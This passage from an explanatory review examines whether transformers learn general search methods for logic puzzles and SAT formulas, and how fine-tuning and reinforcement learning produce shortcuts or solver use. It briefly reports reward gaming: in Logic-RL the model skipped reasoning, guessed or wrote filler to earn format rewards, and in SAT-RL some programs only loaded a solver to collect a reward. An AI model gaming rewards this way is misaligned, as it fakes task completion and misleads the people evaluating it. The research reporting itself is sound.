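Pan and colleagues also tested whether ordinary transformers could learn the procedure from examples. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on traces from a conventional solver. Each training set had 500,000 formulas, with either 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables.

The formulas came from three distributions: pairs that differ in one entry, independent random formulas, and skewed formulas in which some variables and signs are more common than others. The table shows the results for 11 to 15 variables. Each cell gives the percentage of correct verdicts, then the percentage of traces in which every step was valid.

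| Tested on | Trained on pairs | Trained on random formulas | Trained on skewed formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 99.8 / 98.7 | 99.9 / 97.6 | 99.8 / 86.1 |
| Random formulas | 99.1 / 98.6 | 99.8 / 98.0 | 99.6 / 91.7 |
| Skewed formulas | 99.4 / 97.0 | 99.7 / 96.0 | 99.5 / 91.5 |

The verdicts were almost always right, even on a distribution the model had not trained on. Cues such as clause density cannot explain the results on pairs, so the models had probably learned much of the search procedure. But after training on skewed formulas, a model made at least one invalid step on 14% of the paired formulas, although nearly all its verdicts were correct.

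Accuracy dropped sharply on formulas with more variables than those in training. Unfamiliar variable names did not cause the drop, because the researchers had shuffled the names so that all 20 appeared in training. The models could process 850 tokens, and a verdict that did not appear within this limit counted as wrong. The limit left just enough room for a search as efficient as the constructed network's, since a formula with 20 variables takes at most 352 tokens and that network's longest traces would have added about 485.

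Pan and colleagues consider the drop consistent with their theory, in which the size of the network depends on the number of variables. But their constructed network solved formulas with 4 to 20 variables using a single set of weights, so this dependence does not explain why a model trained on up to 15 variables fails on formulas with only a few more. More likely, many different sets of weights fit the smaller formulas, and training did not produce one that also works on larger ones.

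### Methods that a network can represent but may not learn

Parity, which is in TC⁰, shows the same gap between what a network can represent and what it learns. Some kinds of transformer can represent parity without written steps. But as Amiri and colleagues explain, transformers consistently fail to learn it on long strings unless the training examples include the steps.

The reason appears to be the problem's sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes that would reverse the answer. For parity, this number equals the length of the string. A transformer can represent such a function only with weights so finely tuned that a slight change greatly increases the error, and ordinary training rarely finds them. Written steps help because each one depends only on the parity so far and the next bit.

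Training data can determine whether a model learns a general method. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) found that transformers can learn a general method for working out which parts of a network are connected, but only from suitable examples. In other cases, the limits on what a transformer can represent are a good guide to what it learns. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers to track the state of a simple machine over longer and longer inputs, the number of layers needed for successful training closely matched their theory.

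### Failures that the theorems do not explain

The limits from complexity classes concern problems whose size grows without bound, so they do not apply to a failure on a formula with two variables. Such a formula has four possible assignments, and a network can check them all in parallel. There are only eight different clauses, excluding those that repeat a literal or are always true, so there are 256 different sets of clauses. A network could memorise the answer for each set.

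The same is true of the short puzzles in *Pramana* and of the orderings of 11 names that Russin and colleagues used. Since 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points, a model with 32 layers that fails on 11 points does not fail for lack of layers. It may not have learned the method, or it may have misread the clues. The theorems also concern perfect performance on every possible case, so a model could do well on most puzzles of a kind that it cannot solve in general. They do not predict a bias toward answering "satisfiable".

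R1's errors on formulas with ten variables do not follow from the theory either. At that size, the constructed network's traces stay below about 140 symbols, while R1 could write 32,000 tokens. But the traces are this short only because the network compares all clauses with the assignment in one pass. A model that has to write out each comparison could need about 6,000 comparisons for a formula with 43 clauses, or some 30,000 tokens at five tokens each. Whether the same search fits easily within the output limit or nearly fills it therefore depends on how much of the work the model has learned to do in each pass.

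## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning teach

Training makes correct answers more likely, whatever method produces them. If puzzles with many rules usually have the answer "yes", a model can raise its score by answering "yes" whenever the list of rules is long. It will then do well on new puzzles from the same source without having learned to apply the rules. Other training has taught models methods that also work on larger puzzles, or to leave the search to a separate program.

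### How a shortcut earns a high score

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that fits all the training examples but is simpler than the rule the training was meant to teach. A cue that is right only 80% of the time can still be useful, because it removes many errors and may be much easier to learn than a procedure with several dependent steps.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with their rule puzzles, in which a model judges whether a property such as "happy" follows from a list of facts and rules. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards and answers without writing any steps. They first showed that BERT's architecture was sufficient by constructing weights with which the first layer reads the puzzle and each later layer applies all the rules once. With 12 layers, this network solved every puzzle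 up to depth 10, which was enough for the experiment, where puzzles had a depth of at most six.

The researchers then generated training puzzles in two ways. The "rule priority" method draws facts and rules at random and works out what follows from them. The "label priority" method first decides at random which properties are true, then draws facts and rules that agree with this. Either method can produce any puzzle in the range, though a puzzle that is common under one may be rare under the other. Each collection had 80,000 puzzles for every depth from 0 to 6. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent on puzzles held back from training:

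| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule priority | Rule priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule priority | Label priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label priority | Label priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label priority | Rule priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

A model that had learned forward chaining would have done well in all four rows. Compounding errors can't explain the last row, where accuracy is lowest at depth 2 and then rises. Training on both kinds of puzzle together did not solve the problem either. The model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture, but 55.2% on a third kind of puzzle. This third kind differed from label priority only in that its puzzles usually had more alternative proofs.

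### Counting rules instead of applying them

The number of rules is a useful cue because an extra rule can make more properties provable but can never make a provable property unprovable. Longer lists of rules therefore tend to have more "yes" answers. Among the rule-priority puzzles, the answer was "yes" for about half of those with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. The number of facts is a similar cue. Having more conditions per rule makes a "yes" less likely, since a rule applies only when all its conditions hold.

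To find out whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced collection in which "yes" and "no" were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. These are the results at depth 6:

| Trained on | Rule priority | Balanced | Label priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule priority | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Balanced | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

The first model lost 7.2 points on the balanced puzzles. The second model, which had little chance to learn the cue that these puzzles lack, also lost 2.6 points, so the balanced puzzles were probably a little harder in themselves. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless attribute the first model's whole loss to the missing cue. The rise from 57.3% to 68.1% on label-priority puzzles is better evidence that the cue had kept BERT from learning a more general method.

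Removing one cue still left BERT far from reliable, and removing several at once requires generating many more puzzles. If a share p of the puzzles with some feature have the answer "yes", a generator has to produce 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many puzzles to get an even split without shrinking the collection. For puzzles with 15 facts, p was 90.8%, which gives a factor of about 5. Among those whose rules also had a certain average length, p was 97.5% and the factor was 20. Fixing the number of rules as well raised p to 99.1% and the factor to 56. Pairs of puzzles that differ in a single place, like the matched formulas used to calculate ADR, avoid much of this extra generation because both puzzles share almost all their features.

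### Shortcuts in later models

Ariyani and colleagues found the same weakness in larger models when they changed how they generated short deductions. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, M. Roy and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2022 rule puzzles and fine-tuned several small models, including Qwen3-1.7B, on 40,000 puzzles with depths from 0 to 7. On test puzzles with depths up to 11, average accuracy fell from about 90% to 50% as depth increased. It fell faster when they replaced the adjectives with random strings such as "y_hu]", although this doesn't change what follows from the rules. The models may have relied on familiar words, or they may have had trouble reading the strings.

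Roy and colleagues also tested large models without fine-tuning them. GPT-5 solved every puzzle, both with ordinary words and with random strings. Claude Opus 4.1, another reasoning model from August 2025, scored 93% with ordinary words but only 65% with random strings. We therefore can't infer how GPT-5 solves these puzzles from the shortcuts that small models learn from a narrow training set, but even a large reasoning model could depend on familiar wording. According to Malek and colleagues, reasoning models from mid-2025 failed on enlarged versions of simple tasks partly because they relied on statistical shortcuts, made errors in intermediate steps and had trouble with long texts.

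Shortcuts in a test can also make weak and strong models look more alike than they are. In *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of generated deduction problems, the words that a question shares with the text can hint at the answer. When the researchers rescored the models only on questions where this cue could not help, GPT-5.5's lead over Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 percentage points.

### Memorising and generalising at the same time

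A model can also memorise individual puzzles. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this with knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Neither of us is a knave". If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Ben would be a knight. But then his statement would be true, and Ann could not be a knave. So Ann is a knight, and since her statement is true, Ben is a knave.

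This is a satisfiability problem with one variable per person. The formula requires each statement to be true exactly when its speaker is a knight. Changing one statement can reverse the answer. If Ben says "At least one of us is a knave" instead, Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight. A model that had only memorised the original answer would get this version wrong.

Xie and colleagues define a memorisation score as

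accuracy × (1 − consistency),

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and 54 of those 90 in their altered form, its consistency is 0.6 and its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. An unreliable reasoner also gets a positive score. A model that solves any puzzle with probability 0.7, independently of the others, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without having memorised anything. A higher score on training puzzles than on new ones is therefore better evidence of memorisation than the score alone.

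The researchers altered each puzzle in six ways. Two changed the logic and the solution by replacing a whole statement or part of one. The other four gave people unusual names, renamed the two roles, reordered the statements, or swapped the roles so knights lied and knaves told the truth.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. They trained on one puzzle size at a time, usually with 1,000 puzzles, and gave the models either worked steps or only the answers. GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles with three or five people. Memorisation scores were generally higher on training puzzles than on new ones, and reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Changes to the logic caused more errors than most changes to the wording, but accuracy fell close to zero when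 the wording swapped the roles so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. The models may have kept the usual meaning of "knight" and ignored the new definition, which would be a different failure from remembering a particular puzzle.

Yet accuracy on new puzzles also rose. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved about 1% of eight-person puzzles. Training it on only the answers to five-person puzzles raised this by 26 percentage points. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, it solved roughly 90% of new puzzles with four or five people. Memorising answers could not produce these gains, because the test puzzles differed in size from the training puzzles.

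Memorisation and generalisation can increase together because the memorisation score multiplies accuracy on training puzzles by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after they are changed. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.3 to 0.9 while that share drops from 0.8 to 0.6. The score then rises from 0.24 to 0.54, even though the model has become more likely to solve the changed version of a puzzle it solved. Xie and colleagues observed this combination in Llama3-8B, and a second benchmark based on zebra puzzles gave similar results. A high memorisation score therefore doesn't prove that a model has failed to learn a method.

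Faulty training examples also helped, though less than correct ones. Training on answers still improved performance when up to half of them were wrong. When the examples contained worked steps, one wrong step per example slowed learning and lowered accuracy on new puzzles, and shuffling the steps did more damage. But accuracy rose during training even when every example had faulty steps, probably because the final answers were still correct.

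### Why the order of solver steps matters

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, studied the order of steps in small transformers with 42 million parameters. They trained them from scratch to fill in Sudoku grids one cell at a time, using 1.8 million puzzles. The solutions listed the cells row by row, in random order, or in the order in which a conventional solver had filled them. The researchers also trained models on zebra puzzles in the same three ways. The table shows the share of new puzzles that each model solved completely:

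| Order of cells in training | Sudoku | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7.2% | 79.4% |
| Random | About 1% | Almost 0% |
| Solver's order | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Solver's order, keeping five partial solutions | 94.2% | 92.0% |

The number in the first empty cell of the top row may depend on many cells that are still empty. A model that has to fill that cell first must do all the deduction in its eight layers. The solver fills a cell only when it can determine the number, so a model that follows the solver's order can use each new number to find the next.

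The model also has to learn which cell to fill next. When Shah and colleagues told the model trained on the solver's order which cell the solver would fill next, its accuracy per cell rose from 94.2% to 99.0%, so most of its errors had come from choosing a cell too early. The same hints raised the accuracy of the model trained on random order only from about 52% to 54.6%, so it could not reliably fill even the easy cells. Keeping several partial solutions, as in the last row of the table, helped the better model recover from a poor choice.

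Errors also clustered. Each puzzle had at least 50 empty cells, so if errors were independent, 94.2% accuracy per cell would leave at most about 5% of grids fully correct. The model instead got 87.2% of grids fully correct and made many mistakes on the rest. One wrong number early on can make later ones wrong too.

There is some evidence that the model learned elimination rather than just imitating the solver's answers. The researchers asked it about every empty cell, including those it would not have chosen to fill. In puzzles it solved correctly, its highest-ranked numbers matched at least 93% of the options the solver had not yet ruled out, although the training data never listed those options.

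These puzzles did not require backtracking, however. Shah and colleagues kept only Sudokus that their solver could finish with seven standard strategies, and they generated the zebra puzzles in a similar way. Their results therefore concern elimination, whereas Pan and colleagues trained their 3-SAT models on traces that included backtracking.

### Reinforcement learning on puzzles

In reinforcement learning, a model can find its own solution steps. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles with three to seven people. The reward depended on the format and the final answer. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-person puzzles, which were larger than any in training, it rose from 1% to 67%. The model's answers grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens as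 it began to check its work and try alternatives.

Rewards can encourage shortcuts too. Under early versions of the format rules, the model skipped its reasoning, guessed repeatedly, or wrote filler such as "thinking process here". The researchers tightened the rules until these tricks no longer earned a reward.

*Logic-RL* concludes that "SFT memorizes; RL generalizes", where SFT (supervised fine-tuning) means training on given answers. The memorisation study contradicts the claim about SFT, since its models also improved on larger puzzles after SFT. The claim about reinforcement learning (RL) is too general, because the gains from RL in SATQuest depended on how the formulas were written. The two knights-and-knaves studies used different models and amounts of data, so the larger gain in *Logic-RL* doesn't show how much the training method contributed.

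### Training a model to call a solver

A model that can run a program does not have to do the search itself. In *SAT-RL* (October 2026), Sun and Meel trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models to translate puzzles into code for a conventional solver. They first fine-tuned the models on 1,260 problems with working solver programs, then used reinforcement learning on 1,575 of the satisfiability stories in SATBench. The models could reason in text, run a program, read its output and try again.

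The reward had four parts:

| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program can read the final answer | 0.1 |
| The answer is correct, "I don't know", or wrong | 1, 0, or slightly less than −1 |
| The last solver program runs and uses the assigned solver | 0.1 |
| The model's formula is equivalent to the original | 1 |

The second part discourages guessing. If a wrong answer scores −1 − ε, where ε is a small positive number, a random guess on a yes-or-no question scores ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1 − ε) = −ε/2 on average. "I don't know" scores zero, which is slightly better.

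The last part rewards a faithful translation. Two formulas are equivalent if exactly the same assignments satisfy them, which a solver can check. The model may therefore leave out a clause that follows from the others. But all unsatisfiable formulas are equivalent, because no assignment satisfies any of them, so on an unsatisfiable puzzle the model could earn this reward with "a and not a", whatever the story.

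Sun and Meel compared their method with ReTool, an earlier method that trains a model to run code while it reasons. In their version of ReTool, the reward covered the format, the answer and whether the code ran, but did not favour solvers or faithful formulas. These are the results on 525 SATBench puzzles held back from training:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 14.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ReTool | 83.5% |
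| Qwen3.5-9B, SAT-RL after fine-tuning only | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, full SAT-RL | 97.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0% |

The untrained model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing because fewer than 20% of its responses contained a readable answer. At least 70% of the readable answers must have been correct. The low score was therefore mostly due to formatting, as in *Pramana*, and part of the rise to 97.2% came from learning to present an answer.

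The lead over ReTool is more informative, since both trained models could run code. When Sun and Meel removed only the reward for equivalence, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 91.2%, and the share of equivalent formulas fell from 94.0% to 80.6%. Some programs then only loaded the solver and printed a message, which was enough to earn the small reward for running code. Leaving out the initial fine-tuning lowered accuracy more, to 54.9%. With so few training puzzles, reinforcement learning worked much better on a model that could already write solver programs.

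### Transfer to other puzzles and to mathematics

Sun and Meel then tested Qwen3.5-9B on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles that played no part in training. Its accuracy rose from 33.9% to 59.9%, with gains in every category:

| Category | Untrained | ReTool | SAT-RL | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.0% | 92.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Cryptography | 15.0% | 77.5% | 100.0% | 86.7% |
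| Logic | 45.0% | 83.3% | 82.8% | 75.6% |
| Graphs | 37.3% | 55.9% | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Grids | 42.7% | 38.6% | 53.4% | 86.1% |
| Sequences of moves | 18.4% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 52.0% |
| Search | 23.8% | 41.6% | 45.6% | 62.2% |
| All 1,901 puzzles | 33.9% | 47.9% | 59.9% | 72.5% |

ReTool alone accounts for 14 of the 26 points gained. In the logic category, which includes knights-and-knaves and zebra puzzles, it did as well as SAT-RL. SAT-RL's extra training in translation helped most with cryptography and with sequences of moves, such as sliding-tile puzzles. SAT-RL also assigned one of five solvers at random to each training puzzle. Without this random assignment, the model used the same solver more than 99% of the time, and its Enigmata score was only 52.7%, though its SATBench score hardly changed.

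The gain on mathematics was much smaller. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, accuracy over eight attempts per problem rose from 86.7% to 88.3%. Chance could easily produce this difference of four correct answers out of 240. The model already scored so high before training that it had little room to improve. *Logic-RL* reports a relative gain of 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024, but it started from a much weaker model and trained it to reason in text, so the two results don't conflict.

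Training on proofs does not necessarily improve reasoning elsewhere. Marchiafava, Sen and Moua (2025), in *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*, fine-tuned two Qwen2 models on 10,000 proofs by contradiction, each involving up to four variables. An automated theorem prover had written the proofs, and a program turned them into English. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after fine-tuning:

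| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 1.5B before | 1.5B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 80.1 | 78.1 | 43.3 | 22.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 67.5 | 67.0 | 41.1 | 38.5 |
| Predicting program behaviour (CRUXEval) | 37.9 | 36.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 8.4 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The larger model's performance barely changed, while the smaller model's score on primary-school mathematics fell by almost half. Marchiafava and colleagues conclude that learning such proofs does not carry over to general reasoning. However, they report no scores on new proofs, so the models may not have learned to write them. The training set also contained only provable statements, so the models got no practice in recognising when a conclusion does not follow.

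### Solving a puzzle and translating it

These experiments measure different abilities, which a single accuracy score can hide:

| Experiment | What the model did | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on rule puzzles | Gave a verdict at once | Deduction within the layers, or use of cues |
| Memorisation study | Gave answers with or without written steps | Solving new and altered puzzles |
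| Shah and colleagues | Filled in one cell at a time | Elimination without backtracking |
| *Logic-RL* | Reasoned in text | Deduction and search by the model itself |
| ReTool | Reasoned and ran code of its choice | Solving with the help of programs |
| SAT-RL | Wrote and ran solver programs | Mainly translation, since the solver does the search |
| Marchiafava and colleagues | Answered general test questions | Transfer from training on proofs |

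Because the 9-billion-parameter model could use a solver, its 97.2% score on SATBench doesn't show that it can rule out every assignment of a difficult formula by itself. Testing that would require running the trained model on the same puzzles without the solver. The distinction may not matter to a user who only needs the right answer, because a solver can handle much harder formulas than written reasoning can.

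Translating a puzzle into a formula can introduce errors, and a solver will then give a correct answer to the wrong formula. In one of Sun and Meel's examples, the model had to place stars on a grid, and its first program found no solution. Because the puzzle was known to have one, the model looked for a mistake in its formula, rewrote the program and solved the puzzle. In a SATBench puzzle, "no solution" is a possible answer, so the same mistake could pass unnoticed.

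### From small models to the strongest ones

By November 2026, the strongest AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This conjecture from the late 1970s is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP and concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, the determinant needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a power of n. The new proofs show that the permanent needs more than that.

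Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound that grows like exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals exp(k log n). According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean so a computer could check it. OpenAI's paper also came with a formal proof.

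These proofs require far longer chains of deduction than ordering four people or solving a formula with ten variables. The failures of small models on such puzzles are therefore evidence about those models and their training, not evidence of a limit on language models in general.
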